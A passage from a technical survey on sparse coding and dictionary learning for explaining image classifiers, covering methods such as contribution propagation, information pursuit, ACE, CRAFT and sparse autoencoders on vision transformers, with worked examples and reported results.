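where $s_A$ lists the signs of their coefficients. This formula can be differentiated, so a classification error can be traced through the code to the atoms. (The published method also puts a small penalty on squared coefficients, which ensures that the inverse exists.)

Atoms that separate classes well need not be readable. Take the T from the 3 by 3 grid, $3r_1 + 1c_2$, and the upside-down T, $1r_3 + 2c_2$, and suppose the dictionary may contain only one atom, of length one. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the atom's coefficient for each picture is its inner product with that picture. The top bar separates the two coefficients by 4.62. The greatest possible separation is 5.39, from an atom proportional to the difference between the pictures:

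$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 3 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This atom is bright along the top and negative along the stem and the base. It is the better detector, but it is neither a bar nor a stem. If pixel values may not be negative, the best atom keeps only the top row, $(3, 2, 3)$, and separates the pictures by 4.69. This is nearly the bar again, so in this case the constraint makes the atom readable with only a modest loss of separation.

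The dictionary can also be learned without labels. In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) learned atoms from small colour patches of CIFAR-10 images, which are small photographs in ten classes, and froze them. For each patch, their system keeps the 15 atoms that match best, discards weak matches, and passes on only the sign of each remaining match, scaled by a fixed number for that atom. A network trained on these codes classified 85.45% of test pictures correctly, compared with 92.66% for the same kind of network trained on the pictures themselves. With one atom per patch, accuracy was still 81.81%.

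Bakiskan and colleagues wanted to protect the classifier against small, deliberately misleading changes to the picture, and they had some success. Under one strong attack, accuracy was 37%, compared with zero for the ordinary network. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by seven points, but this doesn't measure the effect of sparsity alone, since discarding the size of each match probably accounts for some of the loss. The system also doesn't give each atom's exact share of the decision. Two more networks come between the code and the score, so even perfectly readable atoms would leave most of the decision unexplained.

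### Exact shares through several layers

Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, developed *contribution propagation* to carry the shares of a simple readout back through such layers. The method starts with an *additive* classifier, whose score is a sum of one term per feature, as in the table above. If a network computed the features, the method passes each feature's term down to the pixels proportionally, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does.

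Suppose a score is $2u_1 + 3u_2$, where $u_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $u_2 = x_2$, and both inputs equal 1. The contributions of $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 4 and 3. Half of the 4 goes to each input, and all of the 3 goes to $x_2$, so the inputs receive 2 and 5. Written in terms of the inputs, the score is $2x_1 + 5x_2$, which gives the same shares.

One of Landecker's theorems establishes this agreement for every network made of linear nodes. The dissertation calls such explanations trustworthy, meaning faithful to the logic behind each decision. The claim is hard to fault for linear networks, because the collapsed formula gives a clear right answer. The theorem does not determine the right shares for nodes that take a maximum or apply a threshold, which most image classifiers contain.

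Landecker tested the method partly on problems with a known answer. A network learned to tell pictures containing a ∨ from pictures containing a ∧, both on noisy backgrounds. Given a new picture with both shapes and several others, the method marked the ∨ as evidence for the first class, the ∧ as evidence for the second, and the rest as neutral. Landecker also applied the method to photographs and found that a network sometimes recognized chairs, dalmatians and wild animals partly from the background. Landecker concluded that several popular image collections contain background cues that identify the object.

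The second half of the dissertation tests a common argument for sparse codes, that a code that reconstructs a picture well from few atoms must have captured what a classifier needs. Landecker compared LARS, which solves the L1 problem, with Subspace Pursuit, a greedy method related to matching pursuit, on several collections of photographs. At their best settings for classification, Subspace Pursuit gave sparser codes with lower reconstruction error on every collection, but LARS gave lower classification error on all of them. Allowing more atoms always improved the reconstruction, but classification was best with 8 or 16 non-zero coefficients for LARS and 2 or 4 for Subspace Pursuit.

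Landecker's results show that a more accurate reconstruction can go with a worse classifier. This weakens the argument, made by many researchers, that sparse coding is interpretable because they can check the reconstruction for the relevant parts. One possible reason for the worse classification is that a greedy algorithm may switch to different atoms after a slight change in the picture, whereas L1 coefficients usually change gradually and give the classifier more consistent input.

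### Twenty questions with atoms

*Information pursuit* predicts a label as in the game of twenty questions. At each step, it chooses the question whose answer is expected to be most informative about the label, given the answers so far, and it stops once one label is probable enough. The sequence of questions and answers is the explanation. The method is difficult to apply because estimating how informative a question will be requires a good probability model of the images.

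Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (2023), proved that orthogonal matching pursuit is nearly a special case of choosing the most informative question at each step. Suppose $Z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the quantity to guess is $x^\top Z$, where $x$ is the image, and the answer to the question about atom $v_i$ is $v_i^\top Z$. The mutual information between two normally distributed quantities, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is $-\tfrac12 \log(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. In this case $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the atom and the image, so the most informative question is about the atom most closely aligned with the image.

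For the T, the cosine is 0.96 for the top row and 0.58 for the middle column, and the information is 1.30 and 0.20 (in natural-log units), so the first question is about the row. In later rounds, the method removes from the image and from each remaining atom whatever the chosen atoms already account for, and compares the remainders. Once it has chosen the row and the column, they account for the whole image. Ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit differs only in not dividing by the length of the atom's remainder. In simulations with random dictionaries, the two versions recovered the true code about equally often.

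The questions in the proof are informative about the image, whereas the original method selected questions informative about the label. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of atoms ignores the classes, and they train a linear readout on the finished codes to predict the class.

One such classifier uses phrases as atoms instead of patterns of pixels. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images, which converts images and text into lists of numbers. An image's list has a large inner product with the list for a phrase that describes it. The phrases come from the language model GPT-3, which suggested them as useful for recognizing each class. The classifier encodes an image's list as a sparse combination of the phrases' lists.

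For a photograph of a tiger, the nine selected atoms included "black and white striped fur", which had a positive coefficient, and "salty flavor" and "witch", which had negative ones. "A Savannah" also had a positive coefficient, though the photograph showed no savannah. For an aircraft carrier, "originated in Sussex, England" had a large coefficient but contributed little to the decision because the readout gave it a very low weight. The coefficients alone would have made this atom look important.

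Negative coefficients are harder to interpret. "Witch" may have one because the picture is unlike a witch, or because the sum of the other phrases went too far in some direction and subtracting "witch" corrected it. The readout's shares are exact either way, but they do not show which explanation is right. The order of the atoms is also less informative than the order of questions in a game of twenty questions, because each new atom changes the coefficients of the earlier ones and Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a separate readout for each code length.

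On three of five image collections, the method matched the accuracy of a rival concept-based classifier while using far fewer concepts per explanation. Coding the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures on one graphics processor took about 6 hours with 10 atoms per picture and about 40 hours with 50. Training a version of information pursuit that learns to choose its questions took about four days.

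A list of suggested phrases may lack the ones a task needs. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the labels to learn the dictionary, as in task-driven dictionary learning, but restricts the dictionary to phrases. Each atom starts as a free point in CLIP's space, and the method replaces it with the nearest phrase before using it. Training alternates between updating the networks that choose questions and predict labels several times and updating the atoms once. This alternation is necessary because what a network has learned about when to ask question 12 no longer applies once the meaning of question 12 changes.

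The learned dictionaries gave better accuracy than handmade or suggested ones on several datasets. The questions are again chosen to predict the label, and a user can watch the class probabilities change after each answer, although the classifier is no longer linear and doesn't give exact shares of the decision. Kolek and colleagues' method guarantees that every atom has a name, but not that CLIP's answer is about the thing named, as the example of the tiger and the savannah shows.

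### How atoms compete

In all these systems, it is easier to follow how the code leads to the decision than how the picture leads to the code. Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, present the coding step as an advantage. They trained 128 atoms of 16 by 16 pixels on 1,000 charts and graphs, and compared them with the filters of a convolutional autoencoder of the same size, which computes each filter's response independently. For one patch, the sparse code used 5 of the 128 atoms, whereas all 128 filters responded. About 4% of the sparse code was active for a typical image. Some atoms were easy to name, such as one that responded to blocks of text and another to empty space.

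The contrast in numbers is not surprising, because the sparse code had a penalty designed to produce zeros. Kim and colleagues trained no classifier, so their results concern how selectively atoms describe a picture, not how they affect a decision. Even 4% can leave many non-zero coefficients. Their full code has one coefficient for every atom at each of 32 by 32 positions, or 131,072 in total, so if 4% are non-zero, a linear readout would produce an exact sum of about 5,200 terms.

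The selectivity comes from competition. Their coding algorithm gives each atom an internal state, collected in a list $u$, which changes over time according to

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -u + V^\top x - (V^\top V h - h) ,$$

and an atom's coefficient in $h$ is non-zero only while its state is beyond a threshold. The second term raises the state of atoms that match the picture. For atoms of length one, the last term lowers an atom's state in proportion to its overlap with each active atom and that atom's coefficient. When two atoms could account for the same stroke, the better match suppresses the other.

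The same mechanism makes an atom's coefficient depend on pixels outside that atom. For example, consider a strip of four pixels and three overlapping atoms, $a = (1,1,0,0)$, $b = (0,1,1,0)$ and $c = (0,0,1,1)$. The strip $(1,2,2,1)$ is the sum of all three, so without a sparsity penalty each coefficient is 1. If the first pixel brightens by 1, the best fit raises the coefficient of $a$ to 1.75, lowers that of $b$ to 0.5 because $a$ now covers more of the second pixel, and raises that of $c$ to 1.25 to make up for the lower $b$ at the third. A classifier that uses only the coefficient of $c$ would change its score, and the explanation would highlight the last two pixels, which had not changed.

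While all three atoms are active, the coefficient of $c$ equals $(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + 3x_4)/4$. The picture of an atom shows what it adds to the reconstruction, and the formula shows which pixels determine its coefficient. The expression for $h_A$ in task-driven dictionary learning provides such a formula for any active atom, but the formula changes whenever an atom enters or leaves the code. Showing the user pictures of both the atom and its pixel weights would be a sensible precaution. In Kim and colleagues' images, neighbouring positions are only four pixels apart, so a chain of overlapping atoms can extend well beyond one patch.

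Atoms that don't overlap can also compete if the code is limited to a fixed number of atoms. Suppose the picture on the 3 by 3 grid is $2r_1 + 3r_3$, the code may use only one atom, and the readout gives both rows a weight of 1. The code then contains only the bottom row, with a coefficient of 3, so the score is 3. Deleting that atom from the code lowers the score to zero, as its share implies. But if the bottom row is erased from the picture and the picture is encoded again, the top row enters the code with a coefficient of 2, and the score falls only to 2. Someone who asks whether a shoe would still be a boot without its heel usually means the second kind of removal, but the exact shares of a linear readout measure only the effect of the first.

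## ImageNet photographs: dictionaries learned from a network's activations

The dictionaries for digits, clothing and faces contained pictures of parts in fixed positions, which suited images of centred objects of about the same size. ImageNet, the standard collection for testing large image classifiers, consists of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. A boot can appear anywhere in the frame, from any angle, lit from either side and half hidden by grass. A pixel dictionary that distinguished 50 by 50 positions, five sizes and eight angles would need 100,000 atoms for the heel alone, even if it ignored the direction of the light. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each atom would be a list of 150,528 numbers.

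A trained classifier already handles much of this variation, because it has to give the boot the same label wherever it appears. Researchers therefore learn the dictionary from the network's activations instead of from pixels. ResNet50, a widely used network, computes 2,048 *feature maps* near its output. Each is a 7 by 7 grid showing how strongly one learned pattern is present in each region of the picture. The network then averages each map over its grid (*global average pooling*) and computes the class scores from the 2,048 averages. Moving the boot from left to right changes these averages much less than it changes the grids.

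The dictionary learning problem stays the same, with a list of activations $a$ in place of the picture $x$. An atom is now a direction in the space of activations, and displaying its 2,048 numbers as a picture would show nothing recognizable. To interpret it, researchers look at the image crops that give the atom its largest coefficients, and at heatmaps showing which region of a picture the coefficient comes from. They still have to name the atom themselves. If all the crops show padded trousers in snow, the atom could stand for trousers, snow or the contrast between them.

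A dictionary learned from activations can include textures and other details that NMF on pixels would discard, provided the network represents them. But the later layers may make little use of some of the information in the activations, so each atom's influence still needs to be measured separately.

### ACE and ICE

LIME's superpixels had no counterparts in other photographs. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, solved this problem by grouping superpixels that produce similar activations. For each class, their method, ACE, does the following:

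1. Cut each of 50 photographs into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to get pieces of different sizes.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the area around it with grey, and record the activations.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with *K-means*, which assigns each one to the nearest of 25 centres. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from too few photographs.
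4. Give each cluster a *TCAV score*, the fraction of the class's photographs for which a small step in the cluster's direction would raise the class score.

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" applied ACE to the network Inception-V3 on 100 ImageNet classes. For "basketball", the most important cluster contained players' jerseys instead of the ball. Of 50 basketball training photographs checked, 48 contained a jersey, so the network had probably learned an accidental pattern in the data.

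The clusters were coherent enough for people to recognize. Thirty participants identified the odd one out among six images 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less on how to describe the clusters. On average, 56% used the most common word for a cluster or a synonym.

Ghorbani and colleagues also scattered segments from a class's four most important clusters at random over a blank picture. For 20 of the classes, the network labeled more than 80% of these collages correctly. Its decisions for these classes evidently depended more on the parts than on their arrangement, which helps justify explanations that list parts without saying how they fit together.

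Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE) replaced the clusters with NMF. It factorizes the feature maps before pooling, so an activation can be a sum of several atoms.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, object that ACE puts each segment in only one cluster, that its grey filling may affect the activations, and that its clean-up can throw away useful information. They also say that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. Whether it does depends on how the factorization arranges the numbers. If it puts all the maps of a photograph into one long list, each position needs its own grass atom, but if it treats every grid position as a separate sample with 2,048 numbers, one atom can represent grass everywhere. Another complaint about both methods is that the user has to choose a layer in advance, and the choice affects which concepts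 appear.

### How CRAFT builds and uses its dictionary

CRAFT stands for Concept Recursive Activation Factorization. It uses NMF, like ICE, but on pooled activations from many small pieces of the pictures. The steps are:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to one class, whether or not the label is right.
2. Cut random rectangular crops from them and resize each crop to the network's input size.
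3. Run the crops through the network up to the chosen layer, and average the feature maps over their grids.
4. Put the activations in the columns of a matrix $A$ and use NMF to find $A \approx VH$, with 25 atoms in $V$.
5. To encode a new picture with activations $a$, solve $\min_{h \ge 0} \tfrac12 \|a - Vh\|_2^2$.

The first step uses the network's own labels because the aim is to explain what the network does. Using only correctly classified images would leave out the mistakes that a user may most want to understand. Crops avoid the grey filling, and Fel and colleagues point out that modern networks often train on crops, so crops are closer to the training data than grey-filled images are.

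NMF requires non-negative activations, which networks with rectified linear units provide. The last step is *non-negative least squares*, a convex problem. Because pooling averages over the picture, the activations of a whole photograph are roughly a mixture of those of its regions, so atoms learned from crops can reasonably describe them.

The coding step has no sparsity penalty, so nothing limits a code to five or ten atoms.

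### Splitting an unclear atom

Some atoms have crops that seem to show several things at once. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the network bringing images of one class closer together towards its output, so that a linear readout can separate them from other classes. In the process, different parts can merge into one direction. An atom for "parachute" might then respond to canopies, ropes and sky.

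CRAFT deals with this by returning to an earlier layer. It selects the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for the unclear atom and runs NMF on only their activations at that layer. The new atoms should separate what the later layer merged, and the user can split them again in the same way.

To test whether splitting helps, Fel and colleagues showed volunteers five crops, one of which came from a different atom of the same class. Thirty-six machine learning experts identified that crop 70.2% of the time for the original atoms and 74.8% for the split ones, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.18$). Among 37 people without such expertise, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% ($p = 0.043$).

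Participants also saw a crop that belonged to both an atom and one of its sub-atoms, and chose which set of images it fitted better. Both groups of participants chose the sub-atom about three quarters of the time. This result is only limited evidence, because a smaller set of images selected for similarity to the crop should usually look like the better match.

### Measuring influence with Sobol indices

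To find out which atoms the class score depends on, CRAFT randomly weakens them and records how much the score varies. Each atom $i$ gets a multiplier $M_i$, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. CRAFT replaces $h_i$ with $M_i h_i$, adds up the atoms again, and runs the result through the remaining layers to get a class score $Y$. The *total Sobol index* of atom $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} ,$$

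where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other atoms. To calculate the numerator, hold those multipliers fixed, let $M_i$ vary, and take the variance of the score. Then average this variance over many settings of the other multipliers. An atom that never affects the score has an index of 0.

In the earlier linear readout example, the shares of the "boot" score were 2.0 for the shaft, 1.5 for the heel and −0.6 for the open toe. Each multiplier has the same variance, so the indices are proportional to the squared shares, 4, 2.25 and 0.36. Dividing by their sum gives 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. The order is right, but the open toe's index doesn't show that it counted against "boot". If its share were −1.8, its index would be higher than the heel's, and a user who saw only the ranking might think the open toe was the second-strongest evidence for "boot".

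The index can also detect atoms that work only in combination. Suppose the score is $Y = M_1 M_2$, so that weakening either atom weakens the effect of the other. Each atom then has a total index of $\tfrac47$, of which $\tfrac37$ is the atom's effect by itself and $\tfrac17$ is the interaction. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

TCAV, which ACE and ICE use, measures only the slope of the score for a very small change. Fel and colleagues argue that such slopes are noisy, especially when many layers lie between the atoms and the output. They compared ranking atoms by TCAV with ranking them by Sobol indices on 100,000 ImageNet images, repeating the test with five random seeds. Removing atoms in Sobol order lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order, and adding them back in Sobol order raised it faster. The same was true with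 other factorizations in place of NMF.

This is good evidence for the ranking, but it doesn't test the dictionary itself, because the test starts from the reconstruction $Vh$, which already leaves out the residual. Bhusal and colleagues, whose FACE method adds a penalty for changed predictions to NMF, note that even a small residual can change the classifier's output a lot if the classifier responds strongly in that direction. For photographs of English springers, CRAFT's reconstructions kept the right label but gave noticeably different class probabilities.

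FACE and CRAFT both rank their atoms by Sobol indices, so comparing them mainly shows the effect of the dictionary. In a deletion test on ImageNet with the network ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.89 and CRAFT 0.75, where a higher score means that accuracy falls faster. The methods can also suggest different reasons for the same label. For "rabbit", CRAFT's top atom showed heads, while FACE's showed fur on the body.

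### Heatmaps for individual atoms

A user may also want to know where in a photograph an atom appears. To show this, many heatmap methods need the slope of the atom's coefficient with respect to each pixel. Standard software can calculate how the pixels affect the activations. It is harder to calculate how the activations affect the coefficients, because $h$ comes from an iterative search rather than a simple formula.

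*Implicit differentiation* avoids retracing the search. At the solution, the code satisfies a set of optimality conditions that we can write as $F(h, a) = 0$. When the activations change slightly, the code must change in such a way that the conditions still hold, which gives

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial a} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a} .$$

(The full system in CRAFT also includes auxiliary variables that enforce non-negativity.) Multiplying this by the slopes of the activations with respect to the pixels gives the slopes needed for the heatmap.

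Suppose there are only two activations and the atoms are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (1, 1)$. For $a = (1, 2)$, ordinary least squares gives coefficients of −1 and 2. Non-negative least squares gives 0 and 1.5, and the 1.5 is the average of the two activations. A small increase in either activation therefore raises $h_2$ by half as much. Without the constraint, $h_2$ would depend only on the second activation, and its heatmap would leave out pixels that affect only the first.

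An atom's heatmap shows which parts of the image its coefficient comes from, and its Sobol index shows how much the class score depends on that coefficient. A region may therefore be bright on the heatmap without having affected the decision.

### An astronaut with a shovel and the parts of a chain saw

In the CRAFT paper's opening example, ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap highlights regions of the photograph but doesn't show how they relate to a shovel. The crops for CRAFT's two most influential atoms show dirt and ski pants. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network had probably never been trained on images of an astronaut's trousers and treated them like the trousers of people shovelling snow.

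This explanation is plausible and much more informative than the heatmap. But the dictionary came from images the network had labelled "shovel", so CRAFT could only represent the astronaut in terms of what appears in those images. "Ski pants" may be the closest match for thick white fabric. Editing the trousers in the photograph and classifying it again would test the explanation fairly directly.

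For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues identify six atoms as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the first two are parts of a chain saw. The other four belong to the person using it or the surroundings. A classifier may well rely on them because they often appear in the same photographs as chain saws. A pixel dictionary learned from centred objects on black backgrounds could not have revealed this use of context.

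*Cluster Paths* (2025) applies CRAFT to a hair-colour classifier and finds that the most important atoms largely reflect backgrounds and lighting, such as yellow walls. The paper's own method also points to lighting, which makes it more likely that the classifier used lighting. These atoms could be faithful to the decision without representing objects or their parts.

Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights. The atoms for "chain saw" then mostly grouped crops by colour. The original atoms for engines and blades therefore depended on what the network had learned, as they should.

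### Could people predict the network's answers?

Fel and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's answers, using a benchmark that some of the same researchers had developed for heatmaps. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The *utility* score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

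There were three tasks:

- The husky and wolf task used a biased classifier. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had built such a classifier to rely on snow in the background.
- The second task used photographs of leaves that people without training find hard to tell apart.
- The third asked participants to predict whether a network would answer "kit fox" or "red fox", including cases where it was wrong.

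The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. After screening, each group had 22 to 32 people. The three groups for the husky task add up to 76, although the paper gives a total of 84. One group saw CRAFT's atoms without heatmaps, for a fairer comparison with ACE.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
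| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, atoms only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, atoms and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the husky task, people who had seen the full CRAFT explanations answered correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had seen none. People who had seen only the atoms did slightly better than those who had seen the best heatmaps. On the leaves, CRAFT also helped, but it beat the best heatmap method by only about one percentage point. The paper lists group sizes only for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT, so the heatmap scores apparently come from the earlier benchmark, and differences between the participants could explain such a small gap.

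On the foxes, people were right 52% of the time with CRAFT and 47% with ACE, compared with 60% without explanations. Fel and colleagues say that no method beat the baseline and that the task needs more work. One possible reason is that atoms typical of a class may not distinguish it from a close relative, a problem Herdt and Otero Baguer found with malamutes and huskies. If both fox dictionaries contain ears, fur and muzzles, the explanations may draw people's attention to features that don't distinguish the two foxes.

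Fel (2024) reports a similar pattern for heatmaps in *Sparks of Explainability*. They were enough to reveal biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. CRAFT improves on heatmaps mostly in the simple setting, where there is one unexpected cue to find. Its advantage in harder cases has not yet been shown.

### ACE, ICE and CRAFT as dictionary learning

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that all of these methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Each minimizes $\|A - VH\|_F^2$:

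- K-means, which ACE uses, allows each activation only one atom, with a coefficient of 1.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be orthogonal.
- NMF, which ICE and CRAFT use, requires atoms and coefficients to be non-negative.

Sparse autoencoders also fit the framework, with a small network computing the codes. Putting the methods in the same terms made it possible to compare them on the same activations. Fel and colleagues did this for ten ImageNet classes, using 16,000 images per class and the last layer before the class scores. They used five measures:

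- *Relative error* compares the size of the residual with that of the activations.
- *Sparsity* is the share of coefficients that are zero.
- *Instability* measures how much the atoms change when the method learns them from different subsets of the images, after matching each atom with its closest counterpart.
- *Distribution shift* is the distance between the overall distribution of the reconstructions and that of the original activations.
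- *Implausibility* measures how far each reconstruction is from the nearest real activations.

Each cell below gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Higher is better for sparsity, and lower is better for everything else.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
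| Instability | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distribution shift | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Implausibility | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, as it must in theory, but its atoms vary the most between subsets and all of them contribute to every picture. It can also miss a dog's head that appears in every photograph of a dog, because a constant feature adds no variance. K-means has the most stable atoms but the largest reconstruction errors, because it cannot represent a picture as a combination of parts, such as a head and a lawn.

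NMF is usually between the two. Fel and colleagues consider it the best compromise, which seems reasonable, although a user who cares mostly about stability could justify choosing K-means. None of the five measures tests whether people can recognize the atoms. The argument for NMF on that point relies on examples and earlier studies with people.

NMF's codes are also not very sparse. K-means uses one atom per picture, so its sparsity of 0.95 implies a dictionary of about 20 atoms. On ResNet50, NMF would then have used about 11 of the 20 for a typical image, with a relative error of 0.57. If this error is the length of the residual divided by the length of the activations, the reconstruction missed about a third of the activations' squared length.

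### Why influence is simple at the last layer

Most of the network is nonlinear, but the last step usually isn't. In the networks in this comparison, the raw score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations in the *penultimate layer*, the one just before the class scores. If the weights are $w$ and the constant is $b$, the score of a reconstruction is

$$w^\top V h + b = b + \sum_i h_i\, v_i^\top w .$$

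This is the linear readout from the previous section. Atom $i$ has weight $v_i^\top w$ and contributes $h_i\, v_i^\top w$ to the score.

Fel and colleagues use this to prove that four estimates of influence are optimal at the penultimate layer:

- *Gradient times input* multiplies the coefficient by the slope of the score.
- *Integrated gradients* uses the average slope as the code grows from zero to its actual value.
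- *Occlusion* removes the atom and records how far the score falls.
- *RISE* averages the score over many random maskings that leave the atom intact.

A linear layer has the same slope everywhere, so the first three methods give the atom's share, up to a constant factor. RISE gives half the share plus a number that is the same for every atom. All four therefore rank the atoms in the same order.

"Optimal" here refers to three tests. The first removes atoms in order of estimated influence, and a faster fall in the score is better. Removing any group of atoms lowers the score by the sum of their shares, so the best $n$ atoms to remove are the $n$ with the largest shares. In the boot example, the shaft goes first and then the heel. The second test adds atoms instead, and the same argument applies. The third compares the estimates with the actual effect of removing random groups of atoms, and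 for these four methods the correlation is exactly 1.

The argument fails at earlier layers because the effect of removing one atom can depend on which others are present. This happens in the example with $Y = M_1 M_2$, where no single number per atom can predict the effect of every removal.

The list includes neither of the older estimates, TCAV's slope and CRAFT's Sobol index. The slope does not depend on the size of the coefficient, so an atom that is barely present can rank first. At this layer, the Sobol index depends on the square of an atom's share, which removes the sign, so an atom can rank highly because it lowers the score. In the later part of their 2023 work, Fel and colleagues use NMF with integrated gradients instead.

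The theorem applies to the reconstruction, not to the original activations. The score computed from the original activations has one more term, $w^\top e$, where $e = a - Vh$ is the residual. This term may be important when relative errors are as large as those in the table, and calculating it takes only one inner product. An explanation could show it next to the atoms' shares, like the residual's relevance in MLFR.

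The shares differ from picture to picture, so they can also show which atom mattered most in a particular decision. Fel and colleagues call an atom *prevalent* if it often ranks first in images of a class, and *reliable* if the network is usually right when it does. For "lemon", an atom for the texture of the peel ranked first in 90% of the images. Another atom, for piles of round yellow objects, was unreliable: when it ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time.

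The same analysis suggests that the network mistook an orange for a lemon because their peels have a similar texture, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because it had the shape of a lemon wedge. Fel's thesis describes an interactive demonstration that shows a ResNet's most important atoms for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so users can look for similar cases. They could then test an explanation by editing the photograph, for example by smoothing the orange's peel, and classifying it again.

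## Vision transformers: sparse autoencoders on image patches

CRAFT learns a separate dictionary of 25 atoms for each class. Most dictionary work on vision models in 2025 and 2026 instead trains one sparse autoencoder (SAE) with thousands of atoms shared across all classes. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs in *IRIS* as a well-established way to decompose activations. Other fields have begun to use them too. For example, *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses an SAE to label the physical traits of organisms in photographs.

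The activations usually come from a *vision transformer*, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. ViT-B/16, a version often used as CLIP's image network, divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. Twelve layers update each patch's list of 768 numbers in turn. A patch's list after a given layer is its *patch activation*. Within each layer, a step called *self-attention* updates the list using information from all the other patches. An additional list, the *class token*, belongs to no patch and collects information from the whole picture. CLIP uses this token to classify the picture.

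### A small network that computes the codes

An SAE turns a patch activation $a$ into a code $h$ and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat a = Vh + b .$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first formula is the *encoder*, with weights $W$ and thresholds $c$. The second is the *decoder*, and the columns of $V$ are the atoms. The list $b$ usually starts as the average activation, so the atoms describe how a patch differs from the average.

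The dictionaries have many more atoms than each activation vector has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,576 atoms for 768 dimensions, and *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses 49,152. The extra atoms are there because of *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence for it.

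Training adjusts $W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ together by gradient descent to minimize

$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1 .$$

This is again the L1 version of dictionary learning, and it needs the same bound on the length of the atoms. Stevens and colleagues rescale every atom to length one after each update. A *top-k* SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients, which avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), top-k SAEs with 64 active atoms per patch explained 68% to 83% of the variance, depending on the layer, which left 17% to 32% in the residual.

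Matching pursuit and non-negative least squares solve a new problem for every activation. An SAE learns one formula and applies it to all of them, which is much faster but less effective at keeping an atom inactive when other atoms already explain the activation. The T on the 3 by 3 grid, $3r_1 + 1c_2$, shows the difference. Its inner products with the three rows and three columns are 10, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 3. An encoder that subtracts 3 from each and removes the negatives correctly keeps only the top row and the middle column. But if the top bar is twice as bright, the inner products become 19, 1, 1, 6, 9 and 6, and the same encoder also activates the two outer columns. Orthogonal matching pursuit still finds the right two atoms, because it subtracts the bar before choosing the second atom.

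A trained encoder can do better than this one because its weights can differ from the atoms. But the weights are the same for every input, so the encoder cannot revise a coefficient after another atom has accounted for the same pixels. Fixed weights do help with explanation, because an active atom's coefficient is always the same weighted sum of the activation's numbers, unlike in ordinary sparse coding.

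### Where an atom is active, and why

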